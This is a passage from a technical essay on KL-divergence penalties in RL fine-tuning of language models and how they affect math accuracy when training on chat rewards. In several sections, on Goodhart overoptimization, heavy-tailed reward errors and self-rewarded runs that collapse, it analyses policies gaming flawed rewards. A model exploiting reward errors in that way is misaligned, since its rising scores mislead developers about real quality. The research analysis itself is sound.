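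with σ the logistic function. The reverse-KL result is the odds formula above with Δ = 1. For any β above zero, both accuracies are higher than q but below 100%. The team calls this shortfall the *correctness gap*. It grows with β, and as β becomes very large the policy gains nothing over the reference.

The proof splits the KL into three parts. One measures the change in the total probability of being right, and the other two measure changes in the mix of responses among the right answers and among the wrong ones. Nothing in the reward favors one right answer over another, so the optimum leaves both mixes as they were. If half of the reference's correct solutions to an equation use factoring and half use the quadratic formula, the same is true of the optimal policy's. The whole gap comes from the first part, which penalizes the policy for becoming more accurate. The team's alternative, *correctness-conditioned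 KL* (CoKL), penalizes only changes in the mix among right answers, so its optimum is 100% accuracy with the reference's mix of methods.

How much the gap matters depends heavily on β and on the direction of the KL. For a reference that is right 80% of the time, β = 1 gives 91.6% accuracy with reverse KL and 89.4% with forward KL. At β = 0.1, forward KL gives 98.2%, while reverse KL falls short of perfect accuracy by only about one in 100,000. The reverse KL gap shrinks exponentially in 1/β, so at the small coefficients common in practice it is negligible, though never zero.

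The theorem's main assumption often fails with a chat reward model. When the reward model prefers wrong answers, Δ is negative, and only the pull toward the reference's accuracy, which is a drawback in the theorem, keeps accuracy up. CoKL requires a checker that identifies correct answers, so a developer could not compute it on chat prompts from the chat score alone without treating a high score as a stand-in for correctness.

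### Whether the penalty differs from stopping early

The formula describes the optimal policy, which training rarely reaches with typical coefficients. Suppose the scores of the reference's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Reweighting the responses by e^{r/β} then raises the average score by s²/β at a KL of s²/(2β²). With s = 1 and β = 0.02, the optimum is 50 standard deviations above the reference's average score, at a KL of 1,250 nats. No real policy could find responses that good. At such a small β, the policy keeps moving away from the reference until the developer stops the run, and the length of the run matters about as much as the coefficient.

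Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with various KL coefficients and tracked the gold reward, their stand-in for true quality. The gold reward at a given KL from the starting policy was the same for every coefficient. A larger coefficient only made the gold reward level off earlier, so the researchers describe the penalty's effect as similar to early stopping.

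Penalized runs reached a higher *proxy* reward at the same KL because, among all policies with a given KL, the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward. Any policy that beat it at equal KL would also have a better penalized score. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. A developer who compared runs by reward-model score at equal KL would prefer the penalized run, even though its gold reward was not measurably higher.

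Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL from the starting point, and they do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

If early stopping were also equivalent to a KL penalty for math accuracy, a developer could save checkpoints, pick the best one, and free the memory that the frozen reference model occupies. The experiment didn't test this, because its gold reward doesn't measure math accuracy. One reason to expect a difference is that early stopping halts change on every subject at once, while a penalized run can settle at a fixed distance from the reference on chat prompts as its weights continue to change. Nothing in the objective prevents those later changes from affecting math.

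### How much KL a reward model can support

The best size for the penalty depends on how good the reward model is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by three MIT researchers, connects the two in a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a dataset of M comparisons gives partial information about which responses are better. For any policy within K nats of the reference, the gain in true reward is at most

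$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits how far the policy can move. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy can't do better than the best of those it has information about. The best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more KL adds nothing except the risk of exploiting errors.

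The researchers tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The law fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%. The prompts included math and code, but the researchers measured the judge's preference score over the whole mix, not accuracy.

The supported KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 10.3 to 12.6 nats, and raises the possible gain by about 11%. Under the normal approximation above, a KL of 12.6 nats corresponds to β = s/√25.2, or about a fifth of the standard deviation of the reward scores. A smaller p would require a larger β. This conversion is rough, and PPO may need more KL for the same gain.

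Even a well-chosen β can greatly reduce accuracy on one kind of prompt. Suppose a developer sets β to a fifth of a standard deviation, and on some family of math problems the reward model scores wrong answers half a standard deviation higher than right ones. The odds of a right answer then fall by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, so an accuracy of 80% drops to 25%. The law describes the average over all prompts, which can improve even as accuracy on these problems falls.

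A strong KL penalty may cut the subtler improvements and leave the change in style, which is what spills over to math. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that, in DPO and similar methods, policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

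### Heavy-tailed reward errors

All of this assumes that extreme scores are rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty guarantees almost nothing when extreme scores are too common. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reference's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

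The proof uses a policy that produces extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often than the reference does. Suppose that under the reference a score above t occurs with probability 1/t², so one response in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 0.5% of the time gains about 5 points or more in average reward, at a KL of 0.04 nats. A policy that instead produces responses scoring above a million, five times in a million, gains at least as much at a KL of 0.00007 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 5 would require a KL of 12.5 nats.

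If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, the reward of such a policy can grow without limit while its true quality stays at the reference's level. The policy in the example would lose almost none of its math skill, because it behaves like the reference 99.5% of the time. But the training would bring no real improvement, though the rising reward and tiny KL would make it look successful. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both become large.

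They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Pythia's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. The best string found by an automated search would raise the reward by only 0.026 points if a model produced it 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. These are small reward models from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't rule out heavy tails in newer ones.

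If the error X has light tails and is independent of V, and V has no upper bound, true quality can grow without limit as β approaches zero. Misranking on math breaks the independence assumption, because the error is larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases in which Δ is negative, where a smaller β makes accuracy worse according to the odds formula.

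### Why a KL measured on chat prompts does not protect math

If every prompt in the training batch is chat, the objective contains no term for math. The penalty then does not directly limit the spillover described earlier, and an update that barely changes the model's behavior on chat can still change it drastically on math.

In a made-up example, an update adds 3 to the logit (the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities) of a token that ends the working and gives the answer. On a chat prompt, this choice comes up once, and the reference goes straight to the answer 60% of the time. The update raises that to 97%, which gives a KL of 0.38 nats and, at β = 0.02, a penalty of less than 0.01 points of reward. On a math problem that takes 40 steps, the reference has a 1% chance of stopping too soon at each step and finishes its working 67% of the time. The update raises the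 chance of stopping too soon to 17% per step, and the policy finishes 0.06% of the time. The KL on the math problem is 1.96 nats, but training never computes it.

A larger β would increase the penalty for the 0.38 nats and so discourage this update. But a β large enough to prevent it would also prevent many useful changes to chat behavior, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a change does harm elsewhere.

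### InstructGPT's sweep

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model with the pretraining loss set to zero and a range of KL coefficients up to β = 2.0, 100 times the default. They tested the models on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the results are only indirect evidence about math.

No coefficient fully restored the scores, and the largest ones also significantly lowered the validation reward, the reward-model score on held-out prompts. The paper shows these results only as curves, but its tables indicate roughly how far the scores fell with the default settings. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the original 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 had F1 scores of 58.9 on SQuADv2 and 25.4 on DROP. PPO without pretraining data lowered them to 48.1 and 21.6.

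Some of the loss on SQuADv2 probably came from supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned baseline scored 46.6, lower than the model after PPO, though it had trained for longer than the checkpoint PPO started from. A penalty toward a fine-tuned model can't restore what fine-tuning has already removed. The sweep used the original GPT-3 as the reference, which avoids this problem, and results were similar with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

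With GPT-3 as the reference, an infinite β would make the policy imitate GPT-3, but only on the prompts where training measured the KL. Those prompts came from OpenAI's customers. In a closely related sample of customer prompts, 45.6% asked for generated text and only 2.6% were questions to answer from a supplied passage. A hundredfold increase in β probably failed because the penalty mostly kept the policy close to GPT-3 on tasks like writing stories and marketing copy.

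Human ratings were highest at a much smaller coefficient, around β = 0.01 to 0.02, in a separate sweep that included pretraining data. They were poor at both 0 and 2. So even a coefficient 100 times the best one for chat quality did not recover the reading scores. Adding pretraining data worked better than raising β.

### A sweep with math scores

The Meituan and Nanyang team ran a more recent test on Qwen3, measuring math accuracy after training on a chat reward. Unlike in InstructGPT's sweep, the team computed the KL on 512 math problems from the model's earlier math training and put no penalty on the chat prompts, so the KL was measured on the subject the penalty was meant to protect.

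The team searched for the best coefficient only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They tried β = 0.001, 0.01 and 1 for reverse KL, and 0.1, 1 and 10 for forward KL. The best average performance across math and chat came at 0.001 for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL. Other coefficients generally either held back chat learning or allowed more forgetting. The thousandfold difference between the two directions is another reason not to reuse a β from one setup in another. For reverse KL, the best value was also the smallest tried, so an even smaller one might have done better, and the team tested nothing between 0.01 and 1.

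The team then used the same coefficients for all three model sizes. The table compares a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.001 to no penalty. Math is the average percent accuracy on the three math tests.

| Model | Math before chat training | Math after, no penalty | Math after, reverse KL | Chat reward, no penalty | Chat reward, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.91 | 4.11 | 34.35 | 73.98 | 61.14 |
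| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.56 | 35.03 | 41.23 | 37.45 | 38.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.75 | 56.00 | 23.59 | 49.09 | 37.30 |

On the smallest model, the penalty preserved 30 points of math accuracy but lowered chat reward by 13 points. Stopping the unpenalized run early would probably not have done as well. If that run lost accuracy at a steady rate as its reward rose, its math score would have been about 10% when its chat reward reached 61, compared with 34% for the penalized run. Early stopping could compare better if most of the loss came late in the run. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, for which the team chose the coefficient, the penalty preserved 6 points of math accuracy without lowering chat reward, but the model still lost 17 points.

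On the largest model, the penalized run's math accuracy was 32 points lower than without a penalty, and its chat reward was 12 points lower. The penalty's formula doesn't account for this, because penalizing math drift should pull math answers back toward the reference. The paper gives no reason for the result, which comes from a single run. Training may have become unstable because the team estimated the reverse KL from a small batch of long math responses that the policy had just written, and such estimates can be very noisy. The coefficient helped at 1.7 billion parameters but did serious harm at 4 billion, so a developer who can't run a new sweep for each model should at least test math accuracy early in the run.

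## The same penalty when the reward checks the answer

Many recipes for training reasoning models in 2025 and 2026 use a very small KL penalty or none. They train on math and code with a verifiable reward, usually 1 if the final answer matches the answer key or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward never scores a wrong final answer above a right one, so the policy needs less protection against errors in the reward.

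DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues released in 2025, removes the KL term and loosens the clipping, so that an update can raise a token's probability by up to 28%, but lower it by only 20%, before clipping stops it. According to *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the algorithms DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO all dropped the KL term because it may limit reasoning performance by keeping the policy too close to the reference.

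### Why the penalty can cost accuracy when the reward is right

The odds formula seems to contradict that reason, because it predicts almost perfect accuracy at the optimum even at β = 0.04, the largest coefficient in the studies below.

But the formula describes a policy that can pick out right answers one by one. If the reference solves a problem one time in 20, such a policy can always answer correctly with a KL of log 20, or about 3 nats, which subtracts 0.12 points of reward at β = 0.04. A real network improves by learning general habits, such as checking each step, and these shift probabilities throughout the response. If a habit adds an average of 0.01 nats per token, the KL over a 3,000-token response is 30 nats. The penalty is then 1.2 points at β = 0.04, more than the whole reward for a right answer, and 0.03 points at β = 0.001. The penalty is therefore probably largest where the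 policy has to learn long, careful reasoning that the reference rarely produced.

### Ablations with an answer key

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, changed only the KL coefficient, β. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models from scratch on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions, two written as Python code and one in plain language, then trained them with PPO on GSM8K problems. Accuracy was similar with no penalty and with the default β of 0.001 for every pretraining mixture they tried. At the default, a model pretrained on all three sets switched to a single style of solution, a short Python function, within its first pass through the problems.

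At β = 0.01, the same model kept some of its plain-language solutions, but its accuracy on a single attempt ended up about the same as at β = 0.001. Pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is right, slipped late in training at β = 0.001 but held steady at 0.01. The larger penalty preserved variety, which matters to a developer who samples many answers but not to a user who sees only one.

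Lu and colleagues tested larger models, of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 8,523 problems from the harder levels of the MATH collection. The table gives average accuracy in percent over all questions in five math benchmarks. Their method, PrAg-PO, has no KL penalty and varies the wording and required format of the prompt during training.

| Starting model | Before RL | GRPO, β = 0.001 | DAPO, no penalty | PrAg-PO, no penalty |
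|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.4 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.9 | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

DAPO beat GRPO on all three models, but the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because DAPO also loosens the clipping. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. Training without varied prompts collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, even though the reward checked every answer.

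The team also ran GRPO with β = 0.04, a value that the TRL training library originally used. The larger penalty delayed the collapse, but accuracy stayed well below PrAg-PO's. According to the researchers, a strong penalty restricts exploration and keeps the policy too close to the base model. A long run doesn't require a strong penalty, since PrAg-PO's best checkpoints on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came at steps 2,480 and 2,720. But PrAg-PO only postpones the collapse, and the team says that a long enough run may still fail.

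The third comparison is between two very small coefficients, β = 0.001 and β = 0.0001. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained with each on competition math in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. The smaller value did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school competition with 30 problems a year, and produced longer responses, as one would expect if the penalty discourages long reasoning. The paper shows both results only as curves.

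The smaller coefficient still applies some penalty. In the team's main runs with β = 0.0001, the same method reached 59.6% on the 2024 AIME and 50.3% on the 2025 AIME at its best checkpoints, compared with 57.4% and 47.4% for DAPO, which has no penalty. This is evidence against the idea that any penalty, however small, hurts reasoning, although the two methods differ in other ways, including how they weight each sample, and the ablation had no run at β = 0.

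All three ablations trained on and tested math, so they leave open whether code behaves the same way.

### The same coefficient in different algorithms

The coefficients in these studies aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues computed the penalty against a copy of the policy that they refreshed during training, so a given β allows far more total change than it would with a frozen reference.

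PPO and GRPO also apply the penalty in different places. In the code that Zhao and colleagues used, PPO subtracts it from the reward, so each token is penalized for its own drift and for the drift that follows it. GRPO adds it directly to the loss, so each token is penalized only for its own drift. With β = 0.01, the GRPO run still ended up with a single style, while the PPO run kept some variety. The researchers think the placement is the likely reason.

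Zhang and colleagues point out another problem with GRPO. It averages its penalty over responses from a slightly older version of the policy, but doesn't weight each token by how much more or less probable it has become since, as a correct estimate would. When the policy has not yet moved from the version that generated the batch, the penalty's value is still correct, but its gradient is not. The gradient at each token is that of a *forward* KL, although the penalty looks like a reverse KL.

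Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy has lowered it to 0.02. When that token is sampled, GRPO's penalty pushes its probability back up with a force of 9β, compared with 2.3β for the correct version. If the policy has instead raised the token's probability to 0.6, GRPO pushes it down with a force of 0.67β, compared with 1.1β. Like any forward KL, the usual GRPO penalty is therefore strongest when the policy stops producing tokens the reference favors. A developer who reuses a PPO coefficient in GRPO changes the kind of penalty as well as its strength.

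### What a tiny penalty preserves

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason to keep a tiny penalty. They model an answer as two choices, first a strategy and then its execution, and study training with a reward for correctness. With no penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategy was most likely at the start. With a positive penalty close to zero, the policy eliminates the invalid strategies and keeps the valid ones in the same proportions as in the reference model.

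Suppose a reference model solves an equation by factoring 50% of the time, by the quadratic formula 30% of the time, and by an invalid method the other 20%. With a vanishingly small KL penalty, the trained policy factors 62.5% of the time and uses the formula 37.5% of the time. With no penalty, it ends up always factoring, because each update strengthens a strategy in proportion to how often the policy already uses it. Both policies always solve this equation, but the one trained without a penalty will do poorly on equations that don't factor.

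The theory describes where training ends up, and real runs stop long before that. This may be why Zhao and colleagues saw no difference between β = 0 and β = 0.001. In another of their experiments, reinforcing a common strategy did lower accuracy, even though the reward was exact throughout. When they doubled the share of one Python format in the pretraining text, PPO settled on that format even though the other one had been more accurate at the start. Final accuracy was lower than in the run with less of that format, and it fell further near the end of the run.

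### Math training without an answer key

The strongest evidence for some kind of KL restraint comes from training on math problems without using their answers. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer key with two signals from the policy itself. The first is agreement among seven responses the policy writes to each problem. Each response's score is the share of readable final answers that match its own, so if four responses give 408 and three give 398, their scores are 4/7 and 3/7. The second is confidence, which is higher when the policy concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.

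Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on either signal alone eventually reduced its accuracy to zero. Trained on confidence, the model first shortened its responses from about 990 tokens to about 100. Trained on agreement, it scored 71.8% on GSM8K at step 120 but 0.0% at step 140, because its long responses all ended in the same answer regardless of the problem. The team combined the two signals and then added a restraint called KL-Cov. The table gives the best accuracy during training and the accuracy at step 340, both in percent.

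| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH-500, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 3B model | MATH-500, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 74.9 → 73.2 | 59.0 → 56.0 | 87.0 → 85.3 | 66.0 → 65.2 |
| Confidence only | 72.9 → 0.0 | 51.4 → 0.0 | 82.5 → 0.0 | 61.2 → 0.8 |
| Agreement and confidence | 73.2 → 1.1 | 53.6 → 2.4 | 83.6 → 80.4 | 64.6 → 47.4 |
| Agreement and confidence, with KL-Cov | 73.0 → 64.9 | 55.0 → 50.6 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 64.0 → 62.2 |

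Without KL-Cov, the smaller model's GSM8K score fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260 and never recovered. The run with the answer key stayed above 70%. All of these runs had an ordinary KL penalty toward a frozen reference, with β = 0.005. The difference came from the quality of the reward, and an ordinary penalty of this size could not make up for a poor reward.

### How KL-Cov differs from an ordinary penalty

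KL-Cov first scores every token in the batch by multiplying two deviations from the average:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i)=\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi_\theta}\Big)\Big(A_i-\bar{A}\Big)$$

Here A_i is the advantage of the response containing the token, and the bars denote averages over the batch. The algorithm takes the 2% of tokens with the highest products. For these it removes the usual clipping and adds a penalty of

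$$\beta_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\big|\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i)\big|$$

where π_old is the version of the policy that wrote the batch. The other 98% of tokens train as usual.

KL-Cov penalizes only a few tokens, based on how far their probabilities have moved since the last batch, while an ordinary KL penalty covers every token and measures distance from a fixed reference. KL-Cov can slow a sudden change, but it doesn't limit how far the policy drifts over hundreds of steps.

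KL-Cov is meant to protect *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Earlier work by Cui and colleagues traced most of the loss of entropy in this kind of training to a tiny fraction of tokens. The formula selects tokens that are already likely and appear in good responses, and unlikely tokens that appear in bad responses. The second kind probably dominates once the policy is fairly confident. For example, if the average log probability is −0.5 and the average advantage is 0, a token with a probability of 0.99 in a response with an advantage of +1 scores 0.49, while a token with a probability of 0.02 in a response with an advantage of −1 scores 3.4. KL-Cov may therefore work mainly by stopping the policy from eliminating rare alternatives too quickly.

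The team's tests of the coefficient raise doubts about whether the penalty itself prevents the collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed stable through step 280 at every tested value of β_cov from 0.0005 to 0.1. At the lowest value, the penalty pushes on a token with less than a thousandth of the force of a typical advantage, and the token is no longer clipped, so the penalty should hardly matter. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may have contributed to the collapse without KL-Cov. The 3-billion-parameter model kept its GSM8K accuracy without KL-Cov, though its MATH-500 score dropped by 17 points. However, every run that used KL-Cov with both signals stayed stable, including shorter runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B.

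KL-Cov did not consistently improve or reduce code accuracy. The researchers trained on no programming problems, but they ran two code tests at step 160, before any collapse of the combined reward. On the 3-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved from 4.4% to 7.7%, but lowered accuracy on CRUXEval-O, which asks for a program's output, from 41.0% to 38.3%.

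### Reward quality and the length of the run

Joarder and colleagues also added KL-Cov to two other rewards, and its value depended heavily on how well the reward tracked correctness. With the answer key as the reward, KL-Cov raised GSM8K accuracy at step 200 from 73.3% to 75.7% (p = 0.03) and made no significant difference on MATH-500. It also slowed early learning, as accuracy at step 20 was 57.8% with it and 66.5% without it. With confidence as the only reward, it raised GSM8K accuracy at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%, but accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200. KL-Cov appeared to matter most with the combined reward, which lies between these two. A penalty like this can delay the loss of accuracy while the reward is still mostly right, but it can't fix a reward that the policy can maximize without solving the problem.

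Even when the reward checks the answer, the usefulness of a KL penalty depends on the length of the run. Accuracy barely declined in the supervised runs of 340 steps, so there was little for a penalty to prevent. Lu and colleagues' much longer runs did collapse, and they cite loss of entropy and numerical mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them as possible causes. In those runs, a KL penalty acts as a stabilizer. For a developer who saves checkpoints and keeps the best one, postponing a collapse is useful only if accuracy is still improving when the collapse would have come. At β = 0.04, the penalty allowed more training steps but slowed the improvement that would have made them useful.

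### Why the results don't carry over to chat reward models

Dropping the KL penalty is reasonable when the reward checks answers against a key, because moving away from the reference model generally means getting more problems right. With a chat reward model that sometimes prefers wrong answers, dropping it can lower accuracy.

Once all eight responses to a math problem are correct, their GRPO advantages are zero, and the reward on that problem no longer changes the policy. A chat reward model almost never gives eight responses exactly the same score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges even tiny differences. The reward therefore keeps changing the policy throughout training, and a KL coefficient that caused no problems in math training may be far too weak for chat.

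The ablations also measured the skill being trained, so they give little evidence about spillover to other skills. Cheng and colleagues show that an exact reward doesn't prevent it. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 math problems, and both got better at math. On many tasks outside math, one model improved while the other got worse. In a sample of the Qwen model's answers, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops on coding questions, which were not part of its training.

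The runs without an answer key look more like chat training, since their rewards also become less tied to correctness. But those rewards come from the policy itself, so it can raise them just by becoming more confident or repetitive. A separate, frozen chat reward model doesn't change with the policy, so the damage may be slower and less complete. Joarder and colleagues did not test KL-Cov with a chat reward model. KL-Cov probably wouldn't protect against spillover because, like an ordinary penalty on chat prompts, it never measures how the policy answers math.

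## Which model the policy is held to, and on which prompts

A KL penalty needs a coefficient β, a reference model and a set of prompts. Developers usually use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference and compute the penalty on the prompts the policy is training on. Either choice can let math accuracy fall, even if the developer sets β carefully. The direction of the KL also matters, because it determines whether the penalty uses the reference model's answers or only the policy's.

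### A fixed reference

Reinforcement learning normally starts from the fine-tuned model, so if that model is the reference, the penalty starts at zero and grows only as the policy changes. But the penalty also preserves any damage from fine-tuning, such as the drop in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH-500 accuracy from about 75% to 54% in Bhaskar and colleagues' runs.

The odds formula gives an estimate of how much a better reference helps. Suppose the reward model scores wrong answers 0.5 higher than right ones, and β is 0.5. If the reference solves a problem 54% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 30% of the time. If the reference solves it 75% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 52% of the time.

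A developer could therefore use a checkpoint from before fine-tuning as the reference, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they used the original GPT-3 in their KL sweep. But then the penalty is positive at the first step, and the policy can reduce it by undoing some of the fine-tuning. On chat prompts, that pulls an assistant back toward continuing documents. Using the math-strong checkpoint only on math prompts avoids this. The Meituan and Nanyang team did so in their Qwen3 experiments, using a frozen copy of each model from the end of its math training as the reference.

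### Resetting the reference between rounds

Developers often run RLHF in rounds, with fresh preference data each time. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) put Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through three rounds, scoring helpfulness with one learned model and harm with another. The reference in each round was a frozen copy of that round's starting model, so the second round penalized drift from the model the first round produced, not from Alpaca-7B. The KL coefficient was set to 0.1 in all three rounds, but their formula halves it, so the effective value was 0.05.

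The rounds worked well by the team's own measures. Human raters' helpfulness score for the model rose by 364 Elo points (a rating computed from pairwise comparisons), and the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. These measures don't cover math or code.

Resetting the reference weakens the penalty more than it appears to. The optimal policy of one round multiplies the reference's probability for each response by e^{r/β}, apart from normalization. If that policy is the reference for the next round, the same factor applies again. After k rounds with the same reward model,

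$$\pi_k(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_0 is the original reference. This is exactly the optimum of a single round with a coefficient of β/k. In the earlier example with a reference that is right 80% of the time and a reward gap of −0.5, β = 2 gave an accuracy of 76%. Four rounds at β = 2 lower it to 60%, and twenty rounds lower it to 3%.

The KL logged during training doesn't show this, because it is measured against the current round's reference. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is also 1, each round ends 0.5 nats from its own reference. The KL from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds, so it is 50 nats after ten rounds.

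Dai and colleagues trained new reward models for each round, so the exponent contains the sum of different models' scores instead of a multiple of one model's score. An error that all the rounds' reward models make, such as a preference for confident wrong arithmetic, still counts three times, while an error that only one makes counts once. If the first round lowers math accuracy from 80% to 60%, the penalty in the second round keeps the policy close to the model with 60% accuracy.

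### References that move during a run

Zhang and colleagues replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy during a single run, either at a fixed interval of optimizer steps or whenever a running average of the per-token KL passes a target. They say they did this to avoid holding the policy too tightly to its initial checkpoint.

Their version also saves memory. The reference is the model that wrote the current batch of responses, so the developer can store its log probabilities with the text and keep only one model loaded for training.

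With β = 0.0001, however, the penalty in this setup is close to zero. The reverse-KL form of the method replaces each response's reward R with R − β log w, where w is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference. The penalty lowers a reward by 0.1 only if the response's log probability has risen by 1,000 since the last reset. The method's good scores are therefore weak evidence that a KL penalty with a moving reference helps.

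A gentler alternative is to make the reference a moving average of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\tau\,\theta$$

If the policy moves steadily in one direction, this moving-average reference trails it by about 1/τ steps, or 100 steps at τ = 0.01. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If it does so here, then after 1,000 steps the policy's KL from its starting point is about 100 times its KL from the moving average.

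Any regularly updated reference therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it eventually moves from where it started. It could prevent a sudden collapse like the one Joarder and colleagues saw within 20 steps, but it could not prevent a slow decline like that of the Qwen3 models, which lost roughly a few hundredths of a point of math accuracy per step in chat training.

Whether resetting the reference model is acceptable depends mainly on the reward. If the reward comes from checking answers against a key, drift from the first checkpoint is mostly improvement, and a fixed reference would limit it. If the reward comes from a chat reward model, the first checkpoint may be the only part of the objective that still reflects the original math skill, and each reset removes some of that skill from the reference.

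### Training without a reference

A developer can also drop the reference entirely. The unpenalized Qwen3 runs did this and lost between 20% and 91% of their math accuracy. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, also drops the reference when training on ranked pairs. It compares the policy's probabilities for the two responses directly and trains for a margin between them, instead of measuring the policy's shift relative to a reference.

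The difference matters when the judge has ranked a pair wrongly. Suppose the model gives a right answer four times the probability of a wrong one, but the judge preferred the wrong one. With the scale factor set to 1 and no margin, the logistic loss pushes the model toward the wrong answer with a strength between 0 and 1. DPO starts at 0.5, because the policy still matches the reference model. A direct comparison starts at 0.8, because the right answer is four times as likely. Once the two answers are equally likely, DPO's push has fallen to 0.2 and the direct comparison's to 0.5. A margin makes the push stronger.

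Training without a reference model therefore pushes the model hardest where it most firmly disagrees with the judge. This is often desirable on questions of taste, but when a model firmly disagrees with a chat judge about math, it may well be because the model is right.

### The prompts that carry the penalty

The Meituan and Nanyang team computed the penalty on 512 math problems, drawn at random from the 50,000 in the model's earlier math training. At each step of chat training, the ordinary KL runs combined 64 chat prompts with 16 of these problems and used eight responses to each. In a run of 600 steps, each problem came up about 19 times.

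The team scored each method by the share of the accuracy loss it prevented, so a run with no penalty gets 0% and a model that lost no accuracy gets 100%. The table gives these scores for a forward KL penalty with β = 1.

| Model | Held-out problems from the training collection | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60% | 89% | 64% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88% | 81% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 39% | 12% |

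On the two larger models, 512 problems were enough to protect most of the accuracy on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. Accuracy on other tests was protected much less. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 18.6 points on OlympiadBench without a penalty and 16.3 points with one. Its MATH-500 figure is less reliable because the model lost only 5.5 points on that test, so a small change in score moves the percentage a lot.

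A penalty on stored prompts thus seems to preserve the skills those prompts exercise, and probably little else in larger models. A developer who wants to keep olympiad skill should put olympiad problems in the buffer. By the same reasoning, math problems can't be relied on to protect code, although the team didn't test this.

With the team's own method on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, going from 8 to 16 problems per step also improved math retention substantially, while going from 16 to 32 added little. Chat reward barely changed. The team used 8 in its main runs to save computation, so the method may be able to do better than its published scores.

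Developers can also choose which responses to penalize. *ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only to responses for which a measure of variety in the model's internal computation exceeds a threshold. The goal is to stabilize math training while leaving the policy free to explore, not to preserve an old skill. Selecting responses by correctness is more useful for retention, but understanding it first requires a closer look at the forward KL.

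### Forward KL is replay of the reference's answers

Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL gives

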